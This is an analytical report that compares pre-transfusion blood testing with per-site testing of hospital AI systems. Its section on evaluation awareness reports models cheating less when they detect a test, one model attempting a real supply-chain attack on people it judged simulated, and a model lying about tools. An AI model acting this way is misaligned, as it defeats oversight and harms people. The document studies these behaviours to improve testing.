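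A single setting can also make the tested system very different from the deployed one. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026). One benchmark stopped a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the software cut it off before it answered. Letting it finish, along with related changes to how the software handled the reasoning, raised its score by 85.9 percentage points.

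That was an extreme case. When Berriche and colleagues changed only how answers were extracted from the output, the largest change among the affected models was 79.7 points, but the median was 1.3. A tester who tries a couple of models and sees no difference could therefore conclude that a setting is harmless. OpenAI's badly wrong forecast for calculator hacking, described in the previous section, also came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live one.

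A hospital could apply the idea of the second sample by recording the model version, prompts, tools and settings once from the test system and again from the live system, and having software compare the two records. Comparing a few outputs instead could miss a difference, because two versions may give the same answers on those inputs and different ones later, just as two patients may share a blood group.

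### Known antibodies that the crossmatch missed

Even with the right sample, the crossmatch can miss an antibody. In *False‐negative compatible antiglobulin crossmatches in samples with alloantibodies*, Nixon, Krohto and Sweeney (2018) crossmatched 35 patient samples with known alloantibodies, of ten common kinds, against 240 donor cells that carried the matching antigen. All of these crossmatches should have been incompatible, but 89 (37%) came out compatible.

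The team then looked at how strong an antibody has to be for the test to detect it. Strength is measured by diluting the plasma in steps. The titre is the greatest dilution that still reacts, so a titre of 8 means one part in eight. For 12 antibodies, the crossmatch reliably detected a titre of 2 or more if the donor's cells had a double dose of the antigen, but it took a titre of 8 if they had a single dose. Donors with a single dose are common, which helps explain the high miss rate.

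How much the crossmatch's misses matter depends on how common the antigen is. Suppose a patient with anti-Fy(a) needs blood in India, where 87.4% of people carry the antigen, and the crossmatch misses 37% of incompatible units. Out of 1,000 units, 874 carry Fy(a), and about 323 of those pass the crossmatch, along with the 126 units that lack the antigen. About 72% of the units that pass would therefore be incompatible. For an antigen that 7% of donors carry, such as Mur in China, the same miss rate would make only about 3% of the passing units incompatible, because most units lack the antigen.

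Nixon and colleagues conclude that the crossmatch does not reliably prevent this kind of incompatibility. That is a strong reason to choose antigen-negative units for a patient with a known antibody, as the Swiss rules require, rather than try units until one passes. It is weaker evidence about patients with a clean screen, because some of them have a strong antibody to an antigen that the screening cells lack. One example is the Norwegian woman with anti-Wr(a), whose crossmatch gave the strongest reaction on the scale.

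### Graders that miss failures

In an AI test, someone or something has to notice the failures. This may be a doctor who reads the discharge summaries or a second language model that grades them. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *s* the grader's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches. The probability that *n* cases produce no detected failure is

(1 − *sp*)ⁿ

If a grader catches only a fraction *s* of failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean outputs rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*sn*). With 300 clean summaries, a grader that catches 63% of failures, like the crossmatches in the study by Nixon and colleagues, raises the bound from 1 in 100 to 1 in 63.

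The tester can estimate *s* by planting known errors among the summaries. Even if the grader catches all 20 planted errors, it could still miss up to 14% of errors in general. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones.

AISI has used a version of this method on a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models. Its staff adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating people had found by hand. They still treat the monitor's counts as lower bounds, which is sensible because changes that reduce false alarms often make a detector miss more real cases.

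A large search of test records can miss something important, as happened when Anthropic searched its records for internet access. Anthropic first used AI agents to scan about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and staff found a fourth incident in that set only while collecting records for an outside reviewer. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

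### How many cases are enough?

One tube is enough for a crossmatch because it contains millions of red cells from the unit, and they all carry essentially the same antigens. An AI system may handle one note correctly and fail on the next, so a single case provides very little information about the others.

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each use, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent cases is

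1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a failure that happens once in 1,000 uses:

| Cases tested | Chance of seeing the failure |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The Changi hospital test used about 100 reports, so it would probably have missed a failure that occurs about once in 1,000 summaries. A ward that produces 20 summaries a day would have such a failure about every 50 days.

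Even if the test reveals a failure, the failure rate remains very uncertain. One failure in 200 cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 7,900 to 1 in 36. Still, the hospital now knows the failure can happen, which may be enough to justify fixing it.

A test needs far fewer cases when the tester knows which hazards to look for. Suppose "MS" appears in one in 50 notes on the cardiology ward, and the system misreads it in one in 20 of those notes. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so a random sample would need about 3,000 notes for a 95% chance of including a misreading. If the hospital tests only notes with "MS", it needs about 60. Finding the hazards first is the proposed counterpart of the antibody screen, but it doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of.

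### Twenty checks and a false alarm

Larger tests can raise false alarms if the tester checks many things at once. At Greifswald, 0.25% of crossmatches done with microcolumns reacted, and nearly all of those reactions were harmless. A patient who needed ten units would have had about a 2.5% chance of at least one reactive result, assuming the results were independent.

Statistical tests in AI evaluation usually allow a much higher rate of false alarms than that. If a hospital runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

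1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The hospital might reject a good system, or waste weeks looking for the cause of a bad result that was only luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of checks, so each result must be much more extreme to count as an alarm. But this also makes real faults easier to miss.

Suppose the hospital tests the system on 200 notes from each of 20 wards. A normal error rate is 5%, and on one ward the system has a rate of 10%. The hospital could use any of these rules:

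| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm if all 20 wards are normal | Chance of catching the bad ward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or more errors | 60% | 86% |
| 20 or more errors | 5% | 53% |
| 16 or more errors, then 16 or more in 200 new notes from the same ward | 4% | 73% |

The stricter threshold in the second row misses the bad ward almost half the time. Retesting catches it much more often, with about the same risk of a false alarm, and the hospital checks extra notes only for the wards that failed the first test, usually one or two. The second test must use new notes, because rerunning the system on the same notes would largely repeat any chance error from the first sample.

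The 64% figure is also correct only if the checks are independent, and 20 checks on the same notes usually aren't. If one unusual batch of notes affects several checks together, false alarms will occur on fewer occasions, but there will be more of them each time. Several checks failing at once may therefore be weaker evidence of a fault than it seems.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. A test of an aware model can still be accurate if the model is invariant.

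Recent models are often aware that they may be in a test. In AISI's testing before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, and 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, says that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

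The 96% figure doesn't measure how often awareness affects behaviour. Anthropic comes closer to measuring this by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. For Mythos 5.2, cheema reports that 43% of the audit transcripts showed signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. But Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

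One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of attempts with it and 57% without it. A tester whose materials gave Fable 5.2 a similar clue would have recorded about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

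These results come from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative. But they fit another observation in the post. Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the other tasks built as traps, but it exploited flaws in a coding task that nobody had designed as a trap.

Awareness of being tested can also make a test too pessimistic. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning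 that it would respect in real use.

Telling the models only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them its correct purpose raised their success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. This may explain much of the apparent conflict with peralice's result, because the line peralice added mentioned behaviour as well as a test, which hinted at the purpose. The models and tasks also differed, which could be another explanation.

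An earlier finding from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can make its results look too good. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. Apollo later tested Claude Opus 4.6 and, according to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, gave the model's strong awareness of being tested as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment.

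A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat reality as a test. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means it tried to put malicious code into software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

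A tester therefore shouldn't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in the same scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness was the reason.

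### What realistic inputs can fix

A model can easily recognise a test from unrealistic inputs, such as a simulated record system in which every patient was born on 1 January, or a tool whose responses contradict each other. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) warns developers about such inconsistencies. Real inputs from the site avoid most of them, and Williams and colleagues designed their replay of past conversations partly for this reason.

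Ivanov argues that it's acceptable for a model to suspect a test all the time, including in real use, as long as it can't tell the two apart. Its behaviour in the test should then resemble its behaviour at work. In silent mode, a system that only reads notes and writes summaries receives exactly what it would receive after release, so nothing in its input distinguishes the test from real use. An agent, however, may notice that its messages get no reply or that its changes to a record disappear.

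Judging by eye is not enough to establish that a test is realistic. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that testers need data from real deployment to confirm that any measure of realism works, whether they count how often the model mentions a test or look for signs in its internal activity that it is aware of one. A hospital that already uses an older system has real inputs to compare with, but it has no data on how the new system behaves in real use until after the release.

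An easier check is to run the same cases with and without a line saying that they are a test. If the results differ, as they did for Fable 5.2, the ordinary test results are suspect. If they don't, the model may behave the same whether or not it recognises a test, or it may have recognised the test even without the extra line. The second explanation is hard to rule out for a model that considers the possibility of a test in 96% of runs.

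Realistic inputs also can't provide situations that the site's records don't contain. Last month's discharge notes may include no case where an agent could delete a record to hide its own mistake. The tester then has to invent one, and a model might recognise an invented opportunity for serious misconduct as a test.

How much a model's awareness of being tested matters depends on the fault. A system that reads "MS" as multiple sclerosis because it lacks information about the ward's usage will probably do so whether or not it detects a test. Awareness matters more when the model could have done the right thing but didn't, for example when it cheats, hides an error or claims to have checked a record it never opened. A hospital that buys a summarising tool should probably worry more about the first three sources of error, but one that gives an agent write access to patient records has to take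 all four seriously.

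## Which AI deployments need their own test?

A deployment most needs its own test when its language, population, tools or stakes go beyond what earlier tests have covered. Letting other deployments skip the test would resemble the way many laboratories now use the crossmatch. The weak point is the screen used to decide which deployments can skip it, because nobody has measured how often such a screen would miss a serious fault.

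### The case for testing every deployment

Some faults are very hard to predict from a description of the site. On the invented cardiology ward, a manager could fill in a long form about the patients and the software without mentioning that "MS" means mitral stenosis there. If every deployment gets its own full test, as every German patient gets an antiglobulin crossmatch, the hospital at least has a chance to find such faults. The policy is also hard to evade because it has no exemptions.

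*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (Bennett, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for heart ultrasound, reports growing calls for reliability tests at each clinical site before deployment. The reason it gives is that a good result on one outside dataset doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere. But its examples of how to test this way are studies across several hospitals or groups of patients, which may not include the hospital about to use the model.

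A single test can be quick. The Changi hospital test took about 30 hours, and a program can do most of the checking if it can recognise a correct answer. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 15 tasks with public transport and city data, then used programs to check the resulting tables, files and reports. The team scored 3,600 attempts on one consumer-grade graphics card, and suggests that organisations run the test with their own tasks before adopting a system. Automated checking works less well for a discharge summary, because a program can check that the summary includes a diagnosis but a doctor has to check that the diagnosis is right.

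But a general-purpose model may have thousands of deployments. At 30 hours each, 10,000 tests would take about 170 person-years, and a new version of the model might require repeating many of them.

Many sites also lack people who can write a good test, and even specialists make mistakes. García-Carrasco and colleagues cite a re-examination of ELT-Bench, a data-engineering benchmark. It found that the benchmark itself had errors in most of the data-transformation tasks that agents had failed. A small clinic without a data scientist would probably make similar mistakes.

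A hospital's resources seem to affect whether it tests predictive models locally. Nong and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey and found that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, but only 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins and those in larger health systems were more likely to run local checks. The figures are three years old, and because the hospitals reported them themselves, they don't show how thorough the checks were.

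Separate local tests are also hard to compare. If one hospital counts every missing detail as an error and another counts only dangerous omissions, they may report error rates of 12% and 2% for the same system. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) similarly criticizes local pilots and usability tests because their findings rarely share a structure.

### The case for relying on general tests

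Many faults are the same in every deployment, so a developer can find and fix them once for all its customers. The developer also has more specialists than any single clinic and can run much larger tests, which are more likely to catch rare failures.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each check 300 summaries and find no dangerous errors. By the rule of three, each hospital can conclude only that its own error rate is probably below 1 in 100. A developer who checked all 300,000 summaries in one test would get a bound of 1 in 100,000. The hospitals could match that by pooling their results, but only if they tested the same version and counted errors the same way.

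However, the bound of 1 in 100,000 applies to the average over all the hospitals. If one hospital had an error rate of 1 in 100 and the other 999 had no errors, the average would still be 1 in 100,000. For a fault that occurs at only one site, the general test therefore gives that site no better guarantee than its own 300 summaries do.

Schwartz and Waters propose a compromise called FRAME, in which sponsors share the cost of realistic tests. Large panels of people would use commercial AI systems remotely on set tasks and describe what they did with the answers. FRAME would convert the results into indicators that organisations could compare without revealing proprietary data. These tests could reveal problems like the one Bean and colleagues found, where chatbots did much better alone than with real users.

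The panel members wouldn't be the cardiology ward's own doctors, though, and they would do substitute tasks when the real ones were too risky. Schwartz and Waters were also arguing for their own scheme, and FRAME was still developing the infrastructure when they wrote their paper.

### A screening rule

The remaining option is to screen every deployment and fully test only those that fail the screen. No published source appears to propose the version below, which adapts the conditions for the electronic crossmatch:

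| Electronic crossmatch | Proposed condition for skipping the full AI test |
|---|---|
| Negative antibody screen | The system has passed an earlier test that covered this language, population and set of tools, with stakes at least as high |
| Two blood group results that agree | Separate records of the tested and live configurations match |
| No record of an unexpected antibody | No serious incident with this system at a similar site, or with similar systems at this site |
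| Software that blocks ABO-incompatible units | Software that blocks release if a condition fails or an answer is missing |

The first condition needs some care. Let *F* be the features of the new deployment, and let *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on be the features that each earlier test covered. A deployment may skip the full test only if a single earlier test covered everything:

*F* ⊆ *T*ᵢ for some *i*

It isn't enough for each feature to appear in some test or other, because faults can arise from a combination of features.

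Suppose the hospital has fully tested its discharge-summary system in three places, and the system passed each time. On the first cardiology ward and on a children's ward, it only drafted summaries. In an adult diabetes clinic, it also booked follow-up appointments. Two more departments now want to use it:

| | Second cardiology ward | Children's clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | English |
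| Patients | Adults with heart disease | Children |
| Tools | Drafts summaries | Drafts summaries and books appointments |
| Stakes | A doctor signs every summary | Bookings go out without a check |
| Configuration | Matches the first cardiology ward | Matches the diabetes clinic |
| Serious incidents | None | None |
| One earlier test that covers everything | First cardiology ward | None |
| Decision | Skip the full test | Run the full test |

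The children's clinic fails because the hospital has tested the system with children and has tested its booking tool, but has not tested the two together. In the diabetes clinic, the system correctly sent each booking to the patient, but in the children's clinic it should send each booking to a parent. The hospital can focus its new test on bookings for children and check the summaries less.

### How good would the screen have to be?

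The second cardiology ward passes the screen because its language, patients, tools and configuration all match, but the system may not be safe there. Suppose the hospital fixed the original fault by adding a line to the system's prompt defining "MS" as mitral stenosis. If some doctors on the second ward use "MS" for morphine sulfate, that fix will make the system misread the abbreviation.

Large studies and national reports show how rarely the antibody screen misses a dangerous antibody, but nobody has comparable data for an AI screen. The antibody screen is also a physical test, whereas the proposed rule relies mostly on what people know about a site and choose to report. A hospital could narrow this gap by running the AI system on a few dozen recent notes chosen because they contain known hazards, such as ambiguous abbreviations.

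A simple cost model shows how much the screen's accuracy matters. Let *c* be the cost of a full test and *k* the cost of the screen. The screen sends a share *q* of deployments for full testing. A share *f* of all deployments have a serious local fault, the screen catches a share *s* of those, and releasing a faulty deployment costs *H*. If the full test finds every fault, the average costs are:

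| Policy | Cost per deployment |
|---|---|
| Test every deployment | *c* |
| Rely on general tests | *fH* |
| Screen first | *k* + *qc* + *f*(1 − *s*)*H* |

Suppose a full test takes 30 hours and a screen takes two, the screen sends 30% of deployments for testing, and 5% of deployments have a serious local fault. Apart from the 30 hours, these numbers are invented. The cheapest policy then depends on the cost of releasing a faulty deployment, measured here in hours of staff time:

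| Share of faults the screen catches | General tests are cheapest | Screening is cheapest | Testing everything is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Below 244 hours | 244 to 3,800 hours | Above 3,800 hours |
| 50% | Below 440 hours | 440 to 760 hours | Above 760 hours |
| 30% | Below 600 hours | Never | Above 600 hours |

Screening first is the best policy over a wide range of costs if the screen is good, but over only a narrow range if it is mediocre. In the last row, screening catches 30% of faults by testing 30% of deployments, which is no better than choosing the deployments at random.

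Finding out how often deployments that pass the screen have serious faults would require fully testing some of them, just as Mathur and colleagues ran both blood tests on every patient. If 300 such deployments had no serious faults, the rate among all deployments that pass would probably be below 1 in 100. Testing those 300 would take about 9,000 hours. Even if all 30 applications in the Singapore programme had passed a screen and turned out to be fault-free, that would show only that the rate was probably below about 1 in 10.

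If a hospital group adopted the rule now, it could fully test a random tenth of the deployments that passed. This would gradually supply the missing data and, with the numbers above, add about two hours per deployment on average.

### When waiting is more dangerous than skipping the test

Patients who are bleeding heavily sometimes receive blood before the laboratory has finished any compatibility tests. *Low risk of hemolysis after transfusion of uncrossmatched red blood cells* (Radkay, Triulzi and Yazer, 2012) reports that crossmatched blood is usually available about 60 minutes after the laboratory receives the patient's sample. Uncrossmatched blood is available almost immediately. It is always group O, which avoids an ABO mismatch, but the patient may have another antibody that nobody has found yet.

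Radkay and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Goodell and colleagues examined 265 emergency transfusion episodes. In 17 of these (6.4%), the patient had a clinically significant antibody. Seven of the 17 patients received at least one incompatible unit, and one of the seven had a haemolytic reaction.

Radkay's team found a similar rate in records from a transfusion service that covered 16 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Over about nine months, 218 patients received 1,065 uncrossmatched units. Seven patients had an active, clinically significant antibody at the time, and one patient (0.5%) showed signs of haemolysis. Because this rate rests on a single case, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 39.

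The study may also have missed some reactions. The researchers worked from existing records and didn't know whether the patients with antibodies had received units that carried the matching antigens. One patient died within a few hours, before anyone could have checked thoroughly for haemolysis.

The patient with haemolysis was a 72-year-old man who received three units for bleeding in the gut. His haemoglobin rose from 7.2 to 10.8 g/dL, then fell to 8.2 without further signs of bleeding. His kidney function worsened, and he died within a week. The laboratory had already found all four of his antibodies on an earlier test. A quick look at his history might have warned the staff, although they would still have had to find units without the four antigens while he was bleeding.

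A rate of one reaction in 1,065 units is roughly a thousand times the estimated risk after a negative screen. The comparison is crude, but it suggests that skipping both the screen and the crossmatch is much more dangerous than skipping the crossmatch alone.

Giving blood before the tests are finished can still be the right choice. Even if a haemolytic reaction were as bad as death, waiting an hour to avoid a 0.5% risk of one would make sense only if the delay raised the patient's risk of death by less than half a percentage point. The delay probably adds much more risk than that for someone losing blood quickly. It adds almost none for a stable patient with mild anaemia, so in that case the laboratory should finish its tests.

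The same reasoning could apply to an AI system. Suppose a hospital's software for detecting dangerous drug interactions fails, and its AI replacement needs three weeks of testing. Without any software, pharmacists miss two serious interactions a week, or six during the test. The hospital estimates a 10% chance that the untested replacement has a fault that would cause five serious errors a week. If the replacement otherwise works perfectly, releasing it immediately would cause an average of 1.5 serious errors over the three weeks. The hospital should probably release it before testing is finished, but a tool that only saves doctors time on discharge summaries can wait for its test.

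Emergency release of blood has safeguards that a hospital could copy for AI. Doctors give group O blood, the laboratory continues testing, and in the Pennsylvania hospitals the prescribing doctor had to sign an authorisation. The AI equivalents might be a version that can't change any records, a full test that starts on the day of release, and a named person who accepts the risk.

### What the law requires

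European and US federal rules already screen AI systems, but mostly by what the system is used for and less by whether an earlier test covered the same language, patients or tools.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must test it before putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the current text, requires metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance and that suit the system's intended purpose. Testing in real-world conditions is optional. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, an annotated copy of the Act, quotes its definition of intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use". A test for that purpose is more specific than a general benchmark, but a provider could probably describe the context as adult hospital wards and run one test for all of them.

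The Act does give providers a reason to use data from particular settings. Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, regulators presume that a system meets one of the Act's data requirements if the provider trained and tested it on data from the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting where it will be used.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, such as hospitals, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. The article doesn't require a local test before use.

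None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one planned standard, on quality management, had appeared.

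A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, including units sold later. A private hospital could therefore buy an exempt system in 2030 that nobody had tested under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The US FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI models that companies rely on in applications for new drugs defines a model's "context of use" as its specific role and scope in answering a particular question. FDA expects stronger evidence when the model has more influence on a decision and when a wrong decision would do more harm. The same model can therefore need different evidence for different uses. However, the guidance doesn't cover a hospital that buys a summarising tool.

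US policy requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results they expect in the real world. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists health uses that the policy presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosis, treatment and the allocation of care under public insurance. The policy applies to federal veterans' hospitals but not to private hospitals.

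It also allows a form of emergency release. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the test if testing would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Small, short pilots are also exempt.

The wording of a screen can determine whether an AI system has to be tested, as a recent dispute over hiring shows. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) describes advice that OPM, the government's personnel office, gave agencies in August. Federal policy presumes that AI used for federal employment decisions is high-impact, but OPM concluded that AI which helps evaluate job applicants generally isn't, so agencies usually don't have to test it first. OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's output, the official's own review justifies the decision.

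OPM says agencies had been too cautious and reminds them that they may still use high-impact AI. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still not be covered by the rules. An AI system that summarises applicants and recommends some of them will probably influence who gets hired, even if an official makes the final choice.

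OPM's argument is reasonable if the review is independent, but independence is hard to guarantee. The staff in the study by Gallifant and colleagues, for example, may have just copied the AI's suggestions. The proposed screening rule has the same weakness if it treats a doctor's signature as proof of low stakes. A hospital that accepted that argument everywhere could exempt almost all of its AI systems.

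### Who has the duty and who has the data?

A transfusion laboratory has the donor's and patient's samples on the same bench. With AI, the provider usually has the system, and the deployer has the local records. The EU requires the provider to test the system, but the provider may have no access to the ward's notes. US federal policy requires the agency to do the testing, and the agency has the records but may not have the model.

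An agency without access to the model can send test inputs to the running service and observe the outputs, or give its data to the vendor and ask for the results. Testing the service directly is usually better because the agency can check the results itself and keep the correct answers private. A vendor that has the answers might train the system on them, which would make the system look better than it is on the next test. Federal policy tells agencies to guard against this when they buy AI.

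Hospitals can also keep their records in place and bring the model to them. Bennett and colleagues describe a German project that used federated learning, in which a model trains at several sites while each site keeps its own data. The project retrained a tool for measuring heart ultrasound images on data from 3,226 participants, and the retrained tool was more consistent than the original or expert readers. Hospitals could test models in a similar way, with each site running the same test on its own records and sharing only the error counts.

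This requires the vendor's cooperation. Before it signs a contract, a hospital should secure the right to run its own records through the exact version it will use, and to publish the results. If it can't publish them, the next hospital will have no earlier test to rely on.

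## How long does a test result stay valid?

A compatibility test on a blood sample is valid for about three days if the patient has recently been pregnant or had a transfusion, because either can lead to new antibodies. Other patients' samples last longer. An AI test result has no natural expiry date, but a change in the model, its configuration, its inputs or its users can make it out of date immediately.

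### Why a blood sample expires

US regulations require a sample less than three days old if the patient has been pregnant or had a transfusion in the previous three months, according to CustomsMobile's *Compatibility testing*, a copy of the rule that the site checked in February 2026. *Guidelines for pre-transfusion compatibility procedures in blood transfusion laboratories* (Milkins, Berryman and colleagues, 2012) sets a three-day limit for the UK and also applies it when the patient's history is unknown. NHS National Services Scotland's *Pre-transfusion tests* describes the same limit for Scotland.

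In the UK, the three days are counted from when the sample is taken to the transfusion, not to the test. If the sample is already a day old, the patient has to receive the blood within two days.

New Zealand Blood Service's *Sample Validity (‘72-hour Rule’)* explains that the limit is short because red cell antibodies can appear quickly after a transfusion or during pregnancy. Nobody can predict whether or when they will appear. A patient who received two units last week may have no detectable antibody on Monday and a dangerous one on Friday, which would make Monday's negative screen out of date even though it was correct.

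If the patient has not recently been transfused or pregnant, the limit depends mainly on how well the sample keeps. Milkins and colleagues suggest up to seven days for refrigerated blood and three months for frozen plasma. In older samples, red cells burst, bacteria can grow and antibodies weaken.

The US limit was once 48 hours. FDA's *Recipient Serum Samples* (1994) traces this limit to a belief in the 1970s that a test needed fresh serum with working complement to detect some important antibodies. By 1994, FDA no longer considered keeping a sample longer objectionable in itself.

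The UK guideline also allows a seven-day limit for some patients who have had many transfusions without forming an alloantibody. A haematologist must assess each patient's risk and review the decision every year, or immediately if the antibody results change. A long history without antibodies is only partly reassuring, because among patients with sickle cell disease, the share with antibodies seems to keep rising until they have had about 100 transfusions.

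### Antibodies that fade and come back

Even a test on a fresh sample can miss an old antibody. *Acute hemolytic transfusion reaction mediated by anti-Jkb antibody in a pediatric patient* explains the mechanism. When someone first makes an alloantibody, their immune system also makes memory cells that can survive for years. Once the foreign red cells are gone, the antibody level falls and may become too low to detect. If the patient later receives blood with the same antigen, the memory cells quickly produce new antibody-secreting cells, whose antibodies destroy the donor's red cells.

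A haemolytic reaction is classed as delayed if symptoms start more than 24 hours after the transfusion. No routine test on the pre-transfusion sample could have found the antibody that caused it, even if a nurse had drawn the blood only an hour beforehand.

Antibodies often fade until tests can no longer detect them. *Red cell allo- and autoimmunisation in transfused sickle cell and cancer patients* cites a finding that 25% of alloantibodies became undetectable within a median of 10 months. Reported figures for antibodies to the Kidd antigens are 40% to 60%. Kidd antibodies were the most frequent cause of the 33 delayed reactions in the UK in 2025, according to Tomlinson and colleagues. Most of those patients came to no serious harm, but one death was related to the reaction.

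The best protection is a record of the old antibody, if staff check it before the transfusion. In five of the six UK cases where a hospital overlooked a known antibody, a shared online system held the record, but staff opened it only afterward. *Investigation of Delayed Transfusion Reactions in Sickle Cell Disease Patients* describes a similar problem in the Brazilian Amazon, where old antibodies had returned in four of nine patients after emergency transfusions outside the main blood centre.

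Québec introduced a shared database of transfusion histories in the early 2000s. Bolton-Maggs and Cohen (2013), in *Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) haemovigilance and progress is improving transfusion safety*, report that delayed reactions then fell from 10.79 to 4.23 per 100,000 red cell transfusions. That is about 66 fewer per million, whereas an antiglobulin crossmatch after a negative screen prevents about one reaction per million. Other safety measures may explain some of the fall, but even if the database caused only a tenth of it, the database would still prevent several times as many reactions as the crossmatch.

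A fault in an AI system can have a similar history. Suppose the hospital stops its system from misreading "MS" by defining the abbreviation in the prompt, and the system then passes every test. A year later, someone deletes the definition to shorten the prompt. The fault comes back, and nobody could have predicted it from the recent test results. A list of past faults, with a test case for each, would help. The parallel is loose, because the hospital can find the fault by testing the new prompt, while a faded antibody may stay undetectable until after the transfusion.

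### What can change in an AI deployment

| Change | Example on the cardiology ward | How the hospital could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor switches to a newer version | A notice from the vendor, if the contract requires one |
| Configuration | Someone deletes the definition of "MS" | Software that compares the live settings with the tested ones |
| Inputs | A new note template leaves out a field | Regular counts of missing fields and unfamiliar terms |
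| People | Doctors start signing drafts without reading them | Observation, or records of how often doctors edit drafts |

The inputs changed for the model described earlier that predicts missed MRI appointments. Staff began to record the reason for an appointment more often, which made one of the model's main signals less useful even though the model itself hadn't changed. The silent trial doesn't show how much of the small drop in AUROC came from this change in record-keeping.

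A provider's update can make a model better in some respects and worse in others. When OpenAI moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, lying about tools became about three times as common, while help with violent wrongdoing fell by more than a third. The new model lied about tools almost as often when it answered messages from GPT-5.2's users, so a change in users probably wasn't the main cause.

An update can also make the test itself unreliable. A line saying that a task was part of a benchmark greatly reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1, so a test containing such a clue would have been roughly accurate for Fable 5.1 but would have badly understated cheating by Fable 5.2.

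### When to test again

Transfusion laboratories repeat some checks after a change and others on a schedule. Under the UK guideline, a laboratory must revalidate its computer system after an upgrade, with more testing for larger changes. It also needs a way to find out when a manufacturer changes the raw materials in a reagent. It must run control samples, whose correct results are known, on its blood-grouping machines at least every 12 hours while the machines are in use.

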